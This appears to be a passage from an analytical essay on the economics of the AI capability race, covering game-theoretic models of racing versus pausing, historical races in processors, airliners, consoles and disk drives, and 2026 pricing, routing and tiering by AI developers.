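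This process accelerates by itself only if research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose each doubling of a model's quality makes research *a* times as fast, while the next doubling takes *b* times as much research. Each doubling then takes *b/a* times as long as the one before. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1.5, and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take nine months and about seven. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 2, they take 16 months and about 21. AI still helps in the second case, but progress slows unless the developer adds more people or computers.

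Gan assumes that AI progress greatly speeds up further research. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the labs' race as at the start, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. But the calibration also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. If experiments depend on scarce chips, better software alone may not speed up research much.

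Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave different accounts in 2026 of how much AI speeds up their work. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic's share-sale filing gave that figure and said that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

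Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

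The two companies' figures are less contradictory than they look, because the amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of its progress. If writing code takes 30 percent of an engineer's time and everything else takes as long as before, writing code instantly would make the engineer only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's figures show that AI has changed how its staff work, but not that a doubling of quality now takes less time than the one before, which the condition above requires.

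Weaker sales could also push a developer to use more of its chips for research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the value of serving customers as growing with the square root of the compute they get, which starts at 45 percent of the developer's total. The developer gains most when one more chip would add as much value in research as in serving customers. If customers paid half as much for the same service, and each research chip was worth as much as before, the developer would cut the customers' share to about 11 percent. The real shift would probably be smaller, because extra research also becomes less useful at some point and the developer needs revenue to pay for its chips.

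That calculation assumes the research is still worth doing. If nobody will pay for a better model, faster research has little value unless it makes existing services cheaper or leads to a prize that doesn't depend on today's customers.

### Governments and national rivalry

Governments buy AI, and some of their needs are harder to satisfy than those of businesses. An air force that uses AI to defend against another country's drones needs a system good enough to counter the latest ones, so its requirements rise as the drones improve. Two governments can therefore keep paying for better models without either becoming safer, much as two firms can keep investing without either gaining market share.

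But government sales would have to be very large to replace revenue from other customers. A contract worth $1 billion a year would add only about 1.5 percent to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

Governments may do more to keep a race going by supporting their own developers and obstructing foreign ones. Abraham and colleagues note that successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to promote innovation at home and limit rivals' access to important technology. China and the European Union have begun similar efforts. These policies can also reduce the pressure to race, because a leader whose rival can't buy enough chips has less to fear from slowing down.

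Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the rivalry between the United States and China will intensify the race. The usual argument is that if one country stops and the other continues, the first will be at the mercy of the second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this argument after a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically important work. The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach it.

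Wu's announcement is evidence that Alibaba, a large Chinese company, wants to compete. It is weak evidence that China would continue if the United States agreed to stop, because Alibaba announced its plan while American companies were still racing.

Some people concerned with national security don't think a country should try to win the AI race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding a strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep its options open. They also don't propose restricting the pace of progress.

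Governments could change the incentive by limiting how fast every developer may go, but the White House agreement of September 2026 sets no such limit. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia committed to safety controls and audits, with no penalties. Gan's model predicts that the agreement won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. In the same model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because its rivals slow down only partly.

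### Whether there is a prize to win

This reasoning about a terminal prize assumes that the race has an end. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI is a one-time event that exactly one country reaches first. If AI instead improves gradually, with different models ahead at different tasks, there may never be a winner. Developers would then compete for a series of temporary leads, and their returns would again depend on their position relative to rivals, as in the ordinary product market.

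A real winner may not stay ahead either. Suppose the first developer to reach AGI earns an extra $200 billion a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, that income is worth $2 trillion if it lasts forever, but about $290 billion if it shrinks by about 45 percent (0.6 log points) a year, roughly as fast as recent leads in capability have closed.

Even a temporary prize would be worth far more than a training run costs, so it could pay for a race. But it would give a developer less reason to risk a disaster than a permanent one would. In the earlier example from Tan's model, with an AGI worth $290 billion, leading would still be better than following if the loser got nothing, but following would be better if the loser could catch up enough to get 30 percent of the value.

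Recent leads may be a poor guide to future ones if AI starts to speed up AI research, because the leader would then improve faster than its followers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies whether a winner could turn its lead into a decisive advantage as a key issue, and warns that worry about this could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. The fear of falling permanently behind can therefore keep firms racing even if no firm would actually be shut out for good.

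Followers may even do better than the leader, because they can benefit from the leader's work. Abraham and colleagues list this as one of the possibilities that would change their results. Roussel and colleagues add that the loser might build its own superintelligence after the winner has finished. The winner would then have gained some time but would still be exposed to whatever risks the loser took.

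The last objection is that the prize may not be worth the risk of disaster. Roussel and colleagues' model has two countries, each of which either races or pauses for safety. A country that pauses can still win, but less often. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance that people lose control of its AI. The authors base that number on surveys of researchers. They measure the cost of losing control, C, against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. When the countries are equally capable, each prefers to pause if the other does, provided that

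C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1.

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything), and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to win. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both countries race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

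If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and losing control of AI is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does best by pausing, whether or not its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The country behind races because cutting safety gives it the best chance of winning.

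The severity of a disaster matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because a country that pauses might still win and deploy a safer system. In Tan's model, if one player waits, its rival deploys with the same risk of disaster. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on how close the rivals are to deploying, since a developer can hope to be cautious and still win if deployment is a year away, but not if it expects its rival to deploy tomorrow.

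Katzke and Futerman (2024) also think countries face a problem of trust. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes, then a race could provoke a war between great powers. A country that expects to lose everything might attack before its rival finishes.

Some developers say they would like to slow down together. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. These answers don't show how strong the prize motive is, because even a developer that would secretly break the agreement could honestly prefer everyone stopping to everyone racing.

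## Earlier races in which firms stopped competing on performance

In several older industries, firms competed for years on one measure of performance and then stopped, or seemed to stop. Processor makers competed on clock speed, aircraft makers on cruising speed, console makers on graphics, and disk drive makers on storage capacity. Buyers may have lost interest, or a better product may have been physically impossible, too expensive to run, or illegal to use.

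The reason a race ends affects whether it resumes. If a technical limit ends a race, buyers still want better performance, and firms will start racing again as soon as someone finds a way around the limit.

### Processor clock speed

A processor works in time with an internal clock, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. Until the mid-2000s, Intel advertised its processors mainly by clock speed, and many buyers took it as a measure of how fast a computer was. It was only a rough measure because processors differ in how much they do in each tick, and some of AMD's processors outperformed Intel's despite slower clocks.

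Intel's fastest processor ran at 5 megahertz (million ticks per second) in 1979 and 3.8 gigahertz (billion ticks per second) in 2004. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, puts the increase at more than 750 times, which works out to about 30 percent a year. Progress slowed sharply near the end. The Pentium 4 went from 1.5 to 3.06 gigahertz in its first two years, but only to 3.8 in the next two. Intel had expected the design to reach 10 gigahertz.

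The main obstacle was heat. The power that a processor uses for switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where f is the clock speed, V is the voltage, and C depends on the number and size of the transistors, the tiny switches that make up the processor. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage too, so power rises with roughly the cube of clock speed. A clock that is 26 percent faster then doubles the power, nearly all of which turns into heat.

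For decades Intel had avoided this problem by shrinking its transistors, which allowed it to lower the voltage. By 2004 some parts of a transistor were only five or six layers of atoms thick, and current leaked through even when the transistor was off, according to the New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004).

In May 2004 Intel scrapped Tejas, its next processor in the Pentium 4 line. In October it dropped a 4-gigahertz version of the Pentium 4. The October decision ended what *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips* (London, 2004) called a 30-year strategy for improving computer performance.

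Intel cited heat in some statements but not others. The New York Times reported in May that Intel acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". But a spokesman said that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with the decision on Tejas, IT World Canada reported, and in October the company gave no specific reason for dropping the 4-gigahertz chip, according to Semiconductor Digest (2004). London describes two technical limits besides heat: signals no longer had time to cross the processor in one clock tick, and memory couldn't supply data fast enough.

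Later events also point to a technical limit. The Register (2004) predicted that Intel would probably pass 4 gigahertz in 2006, but Intel didn't. AMD reached that speed in 2011. By 2024 Intel's fastest processor could run at 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, an increase of only about 2.5 percent a year over two decades.

There is little sign that buyers had stopped caring about speed. London expected the cancellation to cause marketing problems for Intel and computer makers, which would have been unlikely if customers had been indifferent to speed.

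Intel turned to processors with two cores, each of which can carry out its own instructions. By the cube rule, a core that runs 20 percent slower uses about half the power. Two such cores use about as much power as one fast core, and together they can do up to 1.6 times the work if the software can divide it between them. A program that can divide only half of its work runs about 7 percent faster than it would on the single fast core. A program that can't divide any of its work runs 20 percent slower.

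Intel moved its research to the new dual-core designs. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reports that Intel brought them forward by 12 to 18 months. The company reassigned engineers rather than dismissing them, and its total research spending rose from about $4.8 billion in 2004 to $5.9 billion in 2006.

Intel could give up on clock speed without letting AMD win, because AMD faced the same physical limits and had already demonstrated a dual-core processor. The two companies kept competing on performance, but through the number of cores, the amount of built-in memory and the work done per watt instead of clock speed, the measure firms had used to advertise it. An Intel marketing manager told CRN in *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors* that gigahertz had historically been one of the main ways to add value and that these other features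 would now count too.

### Faster airliners

In the late 1950s, the first successful passenger jets flew nearly twice as fast as propeller airliners, and many people in the industry expected supersonic airliners to come next. Governments led this race. Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde. In June 1963, a day after Pan American took options to buy Concorde, President Kennedy announced an American programme, and Boeing later designed the 2707 for it. The Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144, which carried passengers for only a few months in 1977 and 1978.

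Concorde entered service in January 1976. It flew at twice the speed of sound and cut the flight from London to New York from about seven hours to three and a half. Only British Airways and Air France bought it, and together they took 14 aircraft.

Supersonic flight was possible but expensive. At cruising speed, the drag on Concorde was about a seventh of its weight, compared with about a seventeenth for Boeing's 747, a much larger subsonic jet. Concorde's engines therefore had to do about 2.4 times as much work to move each tonne one kilometre. Concorde burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 carrying roughly four times as many people.

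A supersonic aircraft produces a loud boom along its whole route, so in April 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. The ban kept airlines from flying at supersonic speed on routes such as New York to Los Angeles.

Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, months before that autumn's oil crisis made fuel much more expensive. High oil prices can't explain that decision, though they did make Concorde harder to sell.

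The American project had ended even earlier, in March 1971, when Congress stopped funding the 2707 before a prototype had flown, although airlines had reserved 122 of the planes. The government had been covering most of the development cost, and Boeing didn't continue alone. Britain and France kept paying for Concorde as its development cost climbed from an estimate of less than £200 million to more than £1 billion. Their treaty had no withdrawal clause. Public money and national prestige kept the race going longer than sales could have, but they also made it depend on a few political decisions.

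British Airways later made an operating profit from Concorde, so some passengers were willing to pay for speed, but too few to cover the cost of developing a supersonic aircraft.

A later Boeing project is better evidence of what airlines wanted, because it gave them a direct choice between more performance and lower cost, which sales figures alone rarely reveal. In 2001 Boeing offered them the Sonic Cruiser, a jet that would fly just below the speed of sound, 15 to 20 percent faster than existing airliners. Airlines preferred to use the same new technology to save fuel. Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser in December 2002 and developed the 787, which flies at ordinary speeds but burns about 20 percent less fuel than the aircraft it was meant to replace. The timing probably affected the choice, since many airlines were short of money after the September 2001 attacks.

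Aircraft makers put their research into larger, quieter and more efficient jets. When Boeing designed the 747 in the 1960s, it expected supersonic aircraft to take over long passenger routes, so it made the 747 easy to convert for freight. Boeing eventually built more than 1,500 of the planes.

British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003. Since then, only smaller companies have tried to restart the race. One of them, Boom, flew a supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, and that June the American president ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. Neither Boeing nor Airbus was developing a supersonic airliner at the time.

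### Game console graphics

Console makers used to bring out a new machine every five or six years, and each could produce much more detailed images than the last. Microsoft did this with the Xbox 360 in November 2005, and Sony with the PlayStation 3 in November 2006. Nintendo released the Wii the same month as the PlayStation 3. The Wii's processor had a clock speed only about 1.5 times that of Nintendo's previous console, and the machine couldn't produce high-definition images. Its controller detected movement, so players could swing it like a tennis racket. The Wii cost $250 in the United States, compared with $300 or $400 for an Xbox 360 and $500 or $600 for a PlayStation 3.

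Nintendo had been losing the graphics race. Its previous console, the GameCube, sold about 22 million units, while Sony's PlayStation 2 sold more than 150 million. Nintendo's president, Satoru Iwata, argued that better graphics were no longer enough to bring in new players. In the racing models described earlier, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up. Nintendo stopped competing on graphics but stayed in the market with a different kind of product.

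The Wii sold about 102 million units, compared with about 87 million for the PlayStation 3 and at least 84 million for the Xbox 360. The table shows the companies' operating results in the Wii's first years. Nintendo's and Sony's financial years end in March and Microsoft's in June.

| Financial year | Nintendo, whole company | Sony, games division | Microsoft, entertainment and devices division |
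|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ¥226 billion profit | ¥232 billion loss | $1.9 billion loss |
| 2008 | ¥487 billion profit | ¥125 billion loss | $0.4 billion profit |
| 2009 | ¥555 billion profit | ¥59 billion loss | $0.2 billion profit |

These figures overstate how much Nintendo gained by leaving the race. Its profit includes earnings from the DS, a handheld console that outsold the Wii. Microsoft's loss in 2007 includes a charge of more than $1 billion for repairing faulty Xbox 360s. Sony's loss that year came mainly from selling the PlayStation 3 for less than it cost to make.

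Sony also had a reason outside the console market to accept losses. The PlayStation 3 contained a player for Blu-ray, Sony's format for high-definition films. The player made the console more expensive, but it helped Blu-ray defeat a rival format in 2008.

The Wii is the clearest of the four cases of buyers not caring about more performance, but many players still paid for better graphics. Sony's and Microsoft's high-definition consoles together sold about 171 million units, far more than the Wii, and both companies released more powerful consoles in 2013 and 2020.

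Console makers found cheaper ways to race. Sony had developed the PlayStation 3's unusual processor with IBM and Toshiba at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, but for the PlayStation 4 it used a chip that AMD had adapted from its designs for ordinary computers. Nintendo's research spending, however, rose during the Wii's first years, even though the company had stopped pursuing the best graphics.

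Nintendo's advantage didn't last. Wii sales peaked at about 26 million in the year to March 2009 and fell below 10 million three years later. The next console, the Wii U, sold fewer than 14 million, and Nintendo made an operating loss three years in a row. In 2017 it released the Switch, which was again less powerful than its rivals but was also portable, and sold more than 150 million. Nintendo profited from leaving the performance race when it offered something else that buyers wanted.

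### Disk drive capacity

Disk drives were Christensen's main example of overshooting, yet their makers never stopped competing on capacity. The data that fit on a square inch of disk grew from about 50 thousand bits in 1967 to 1.1 billion in 1995, according to *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997). The established firms led every such advance. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing one component, a new type of head for reading and writing data.

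Over time, customers bought smaller disk drives. The first drives used disks 24 inches across, and later generations used disks of 14, 8, 5.25 and 3.5 inches. In each generation, drive capacity grew faster than the storage in the typical computer those drives were made for.

| Computer | Yearly growth in storage per typical computer | Drive | Yearly growth in capacity of new drives |
|---|---|---|---|
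| Mainframe | 15% | 14-inch | 22% |
| Minicomputer | 25% | 8-inch | more than 40% |
| Desktop | 25% | 5.25-inch | about 50% |

Smaller disk drives at first held too little for minicomputers but later caught up. In 1980 the first 5.25-inch drives held 5 or 10 megabytes, while minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60. If capacity grew by 50 percent a year and requirements by 25 percent, drives that started at 10 megabytes would take about nine years to meet a requirement that started at 50.

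Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch disk drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by early 1985. Its desktop customers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes, and the prototypes held only 20 at a higher cost per megabyte, so Seagate cancelled the project. Makers of portable computers were willing to accept those drawbacks for a lighter, sturdier drive. When Seagate began selling 3.5-inch drives in 1988, the industry had already sold nearly $750 million worth of them.

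Christensen's comparison is weaker evidence that buyers had all the storage they wanted, because it measures what people bought at the prices of the time, not what they could have used. He reports that the price of a megabyte fell by about 5 percent a quarter, or 19 percent a year. If desktop storage followed that trend, a typical buyer who bought 25 percent more capacity each year was spending about the same amount (1.25 × 0.81 is roughly 1). That pattern fits a buyer with a fixed budget better than one who had enough storage.

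### Why established drive makers waited

Christensen thought established firms missed each new drive size because they listened to their existing customers. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) tested another explanation, the replacement effect described earlier, in which new drives would take sales from a firm's old ones. He estimated that this effect explains at least 57 percent of the gap between established firms and newcomers in adopting the new generation.

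The study covers the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, when both sizes competed for use in desktop computers. In a 2013 draft, Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, and then how much profit a firm would make with any number of rivals. The estimated cost of adopting the new drives is the figure that best explains when firms adopted them. Igami then simulated the industry with each established firm split in two, so that the half deciding whether to adopt the new drives ignored any lost sales of old ones.

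In the draft, adopting the new generation cost established firms less than half as much as newcomers, which is evidence against the idea that they were simply too slow or bureaucratic. The comparison overstates their advantage, though, because a newcomer's cost includes entering the industry as well as developing the drive. Established firms also feared being too late, and without this motive to get in before rivals, they would have lagged 59 percent further behind.

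In these simulations, the chance that an established firm would adopt the new drives in a given year rose to a peak of 37 percent as 1988 approached, then dropped to about 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making them, and too little profit was left for another. A firm that holds back to protect its existing sales may therefore never find a good time to start.

### From a dozen drive makers to three

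The hard disk drive industry had about a dozen major firms in 1996 and three in 2015: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. Igami and Uetake (2016), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, write that buyers hardly distinguished one maker from another. Peter Knight, a former industry executive, told them that computer makers "bought the lowest-price product that had reasonable quality."

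Drives kept improving even though customers didn't care whose drive they bought. All the firms sold similar capacities at any given time, but a firm that fell behind on recording density would have needed more parts to store the same amount of data. Density had become a way to compete on cost, so firms had to keep increasing it.

Many firms left the industry by selling themselves to a rival. Another veteran, Reggie Murray, said of these mergers, "it's cheaper to buy them than to compete with them." In Igami and Uetake's estimates, a firm's incentive to innovate increases steeply as the number of firms rises from one to three. With more than three, it may rise further, stay level or fall, depending on how productive the firm is and how long the industry has left. These estimates imply that the industry could shrink to three firms without losing most of its incentive to innovate, but a merger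 that left only one or two would weaken it considerably.

Igami and Uetake called the disk drive industry mature and declining, and their model assumes that demand eventually falls to zero. Ten years later, drive makers couldn't keep up with orders. heise online's *WD and Seagate confirm* reports that Western Digital and Seagate had sold nearly all of their 2026 output in advance, mostly to companies building AI data centres.

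Seagate's revenue rose 61 percent from a year earlier to $4.23 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 October 2026, according to *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. About 90 percent of the capacity Seagate shipped went to data centres, and it had promised most of its data-centre output through 2028. Seagate plans to meet the demand by fitting more data on each disk rather than making many more drives. The storage company Horizon Technology says Seagate is already shipping 44-terabyte drives and all three hard-drive makers are aiming for 100 terabytes.

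This growth followed a severe slump in 2022 and 2023, when drive makers had too much stock. The boom could end if companies build fewer data centres. Still, a desktop user's satisfaction with 40 megabytes in 1988 is a poor guide to how much storage the whole economy would eventually use.

### What ended each race

| Race | Why firms stopped | Did buyers still want more? | Where research went | Did the race resume? |
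|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed, 2004 | Heat and other technical limits | Yes | More cores, lower power use | Clock speeds rose slowly; competition on overall performance continued |
| Airliner speed, 1970s | Fuel cost, noise rules, loss of state funding | Yes, but too few would pay | Larger, quieter, more efficient jets | Only among smaller firms |
| Console graphics, 2006 | Nintendo chose to leave | Some did | Controllers and portable consoles | Sony and Microsoft never stopped |
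| Disk drive capacity, 1980s onwards | They didn't stop, but smaller drives displaced larger ones | Yes, though some preferred a smaller drive | Recording density and smaller drives | It never stopped, and AI data centres increased demand |

None of these industries stopped racing because all its buyers lost interest. Nintendo's case comes closest, but its two rivals kept competing on performance. Research moved to other goals more often than it ended. The exception was the 2707, a large development programme that closed because its public funding ended.

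It can be hard to tell from sales data whether performance leveled off because of technical limits or because buyers had enough of it. Clock speeds leveled off in computers sold between 2005 and 2010 because nobody could offer a much faster clock. Buyers chose machines for their price, weight and battery life, so someone looking at those sales might have concluded that people had enough speed. A better test is whether buyers pay extra for more performance when it is available.

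AI could produce the same confusion. If extra computing power stopped making models much more capable, customers would have little reason to pay for each new release, and cheap models would catch up with expensive ones. That would look like overshooting even if customers badly wanted a more capable model. As described earlier, buyers were still paying higher prices for more capable models as of mid-2026, which is evidence that this had not happened by then.

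Firms can also stop competing on one measure of performance but continue on others, as chipmakers did with clock speed. AI developers might stop advertising scores on standard tests, or those tests might become too easy to separate the best models. Neither would mean that the capability race had ended, since developers could still compete on the length and difficulty of the tasks their models can complete.

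### Expensive frontier models

*Fable & The End of the Free Lunch* (Breunig, 2026) compares frontier models in 2026 with processors after 2004. Programmers once had little reason to make their software efficient, because a faster processor would soon arrive. When processors stopped getting faster, programmers had to think about how to divide work between cores. Breunig argues that Claude Fable had a similar effect on people building AI software. It was very capable, but so expensive that they began to divide tasks between models. For example, they might use Fable to plan a program, then have GLM 5.2 write it at about a ninth of the cost.

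The comparison with processors holds for how customers adapted, but not for why. After 2004, no one could buy a processor with a much faster clock at any reasonable price. Fable, however, was on sale, and customers decided it wasn't worth the price for many tasks. Fable's customers were more like the airlines that chose lower fuel bills over the Sonic Cruiser.

A major difference from airliners is that AI capability is getting cheaper quickly. Supersonic flights remained expensive because the physics that made Concorde burn so much fuel didn't change. If the price of AI capability keeps falling by 71 percent a year, the rate given earlier, capability that now costs nine times as much as GLM 5.2 would fall to GLM 5.2's current price in about 21 months.

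Breunig doubts that this will bring customers back to the largest model for everything, because cheaper models will benefit from the same improvements. That seems right for tasks that a cheap model already does well, but it is less convincing for tasks that only the most capable model can do, where falling prices make new uses affordable.

### Products with one job and products with many

An airliner does only one task, carrying passengers between two places, so a faster one can never save more than the length of the original flight. Doubling an airliner's speed cuts a seven-hour flight to three and a half hours, and doubling it again saves only another hour and three quarters. The gains shrink as they do for the household with a fixed list of tasks, described earlier.

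Processors and disk drives go into machines that people can put to new uses. Digital photographs, online video and AI all needed more storage and computing power than earlier uses, so demand for better processors and drives kept returning, often from new customers. AI models seem more like these products than like airliners, since people may use a more capable model for work they didn't give its predecessor.

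People can also find new uses for AI faster than they did for disk drives. A drive was useful for storing films only once people had video files, fast enough connections and software to play them. A customer can try a new AI model on a new task the day it comes out. Many companies will still have to change their software, staff and procedures before they can use the model widely, so demand could lag behind capability for years.

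Firms can fail even when their product has many uses. Of the 17 disk drive makers in 1976, all but IBM's operation had failed or been acquired by 1995. Another 129 firms entered the industry in that time, and 109 of them also failed. An AI developer could fail during a lull, even if customers eventually wanted far more capability than it offered.

Processors also show that a general-purpose product can reach a technical limit. If AI models reached one, customers wanting to use them for many different tasks wouldn't remove it. Developers would have to find another way to improve performance, as Intel and AMD did with multiple cores.

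### Choosing cases by how they ended

People usually remember these races because they ended or seemed to, so they can help explain how a race stops but not how often races stop. If firms in 100 industries were racing on performance in 1980 and only four of those races later ended, the histories of those four would read the same as if 90 had ended. In high-frequency trading, by contrast, firms kept spending on speed for years with little benefit to investors.

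To make a fair estimate, a researcher would list industries that were racing at a chosen date, then follow all of them to see which stopped. The researcher would also need a consistent definition of stopping. The processor race nearly ended in 2004 if measured by clock speed, but it continued if measured by the amount of work a processor can do.

The conclusion also depends on when one looks. The 1971 vote against the 2707 didn't end supersonic travel, and Concorde carried its first paying passengers five years later. In 2009 Nintendo's profits made leaving the graphics race look like a lasting success, but by 2014 the company had lost money three years running. As of late 2026, the evidence from AI covers less than three years of the market, which is less time than Seagate took to change its mind about the 3.5-inch drive.

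## What AI firms do when performance pays less

A firm that earns less from better performance can cut prices, sell cheaper products alongside its best one, let rivals lead, or delay its next product. AI companies did all four in 2026. Any of these can have other causes, so it matters what the companies were doing with their best models at the same time.

### Cutting prices

On 21 September 2026, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.7 and promoted its performance for the price. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that rivals' new models wiped out much of that advantage within 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cost its top business customers half as much as the previous versions. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Earlier that month, DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash, which it said beat its previous flagship on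 several tests. Use of the model on OpenRouter rose 172 percent in a week.

A developer that cuts its price by 50 percent needs twice as much use to bring in the same revenue, and one that cuts it by 40 percent needs two thirds more. Mills cites Citadel Securities research that found total AI spending was rising as prices fell. But spending by Ramp's customers hardly grew in October, so lower prices may not always bring in more money.

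These lower prices all came with new models, so they are weak evidence that the companies had given up on performance.

Prices have been falling like this for years. In September, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 92 percent, compared with the 71 percent that Zhang and colleagues found. The rate depends heavily on the test. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year, on a mathematics competition, to 1,000-fold. The fastest of these figures probably overstate how quickly useful work gets cheaper, because developers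 can make a small model good at one test without making it good at everything customers need.

### Why efficiency also helps the frontier

Many methods help make models both cheaper and better, so work on cheaper models doesn't simply replace work on better ones. Developers train models partly by having them attempt large numbers of tasks and reinforcing what works. Much of the cost of this training comes from running the model, so a model that is cheaper to run is also cheaper to improve.

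Suppose a developer spends $4 billion a year on compute for customers and $6 billion on compute for research, including $3 billion for running models. If it halves the cost of running models, that $3 billion buys what used to cost $6 billion, and its whole research budget buys what used to cost $9 billion. If customers' use stays the same, the developer also saves $2 billion on serving them, which it can put into research. If their use doubles, it saves nothing on serving them but can still do the extra research.

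Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Developers can use that capacity to serve customers or to train the next model.

Some efficiency work competes with capability research for researchers' time, and a method for shrinking a model may be useless for building a larger one. But when a company makes a cheap model by distilling its best one, the cheap model usually remains less capable than the original. The company therefore needs a better top model before it can make a much better cheap one, which gives it a reason to keep advancing the frontier even if most of its customers only buy the cheap version.

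### Selling a range of models

Mid-tier models delivered 90 percent of a flagship's capability at a sixth of the cost, according to *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026). Developers can respond by selling both tiers. OpenAI offers Sol and Luna below its top model, Astra, and Anthropic offers Opus below Fable.

OpenAI lacked enough capacity for its best model not long before it cut prices lower in its range. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. People clearly wanted the best model, but subscribers pay a flat fee, so the shortage doesn't show that they would have paid more for each task.

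A company with access to several models can use a router, software that sends each task to a suitable model. Suppose the company has 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. The top model costs $6 a task and can do them all, while a cheap model costs $1 a task and can do only the easy ones.

| | Paid for the top model | Paid for the cheap model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top model does everything | $600 | $0 | $600 |
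| Router sends easy tasks to the cheap model | $60 | $90 | $150 |
| Router, with the savings spent on 75 more hard tasks | $510 | $90 | $600 |

Without a router, this customer would also send its easy tasks to the developer that is best at hard ones. Routing the easy tasks to a cheap model cuts that developer's revenue from the customer to a tenth, unless the developer also sells the cheap model or the customer finds more hard work to do. Routing can therefore make having the best model less valuable, even when the customer needs that model as much as before.

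Routing also makes it easier to switch suppliers. Google's new agent chooses a model for each job based on quality and cost, for now between Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Patience argues that this lets Google compete to supply the agent without first proving that its model is better. Microsoft has released a small model, Microsoft-Decision-1, just for routing requests. A company that controls the router can keep its customers without having the best model, but the companies supplying it with models can lose work as soon as a rival's model does the job better or more cheaply.

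### Letting others lead

By August 2026 the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said publicly that they were comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thinks they were responding to customers' complaints about cost. On this reading, both companies want to direct customers to the right model for each job and offer their own models mainly where that lowers the price.

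These are weak examples of firms leaving the race. Neither company was at the frontier when its chief executive spoke, and both say they are still working towards it. They are also large investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, so they have access to frontier models and profit when those companies do well. Owning part of a rival also reduces the gain from taking its customers. If a company takes $1 billion of profit from a rival it owns a fifth of, it loses $200 million through its stake.

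A firm can also publish an open-weight model and stay at the frontier. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, which can run on two desktop computers, three days after releasing its frontier model, Muse Wonder. Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force through which to sell Muse Wonder, and that the free model will be good enough for many of the buyers Muse Wonder would need. An open-weight model can also limit what other developers charge, even if few customers use it.

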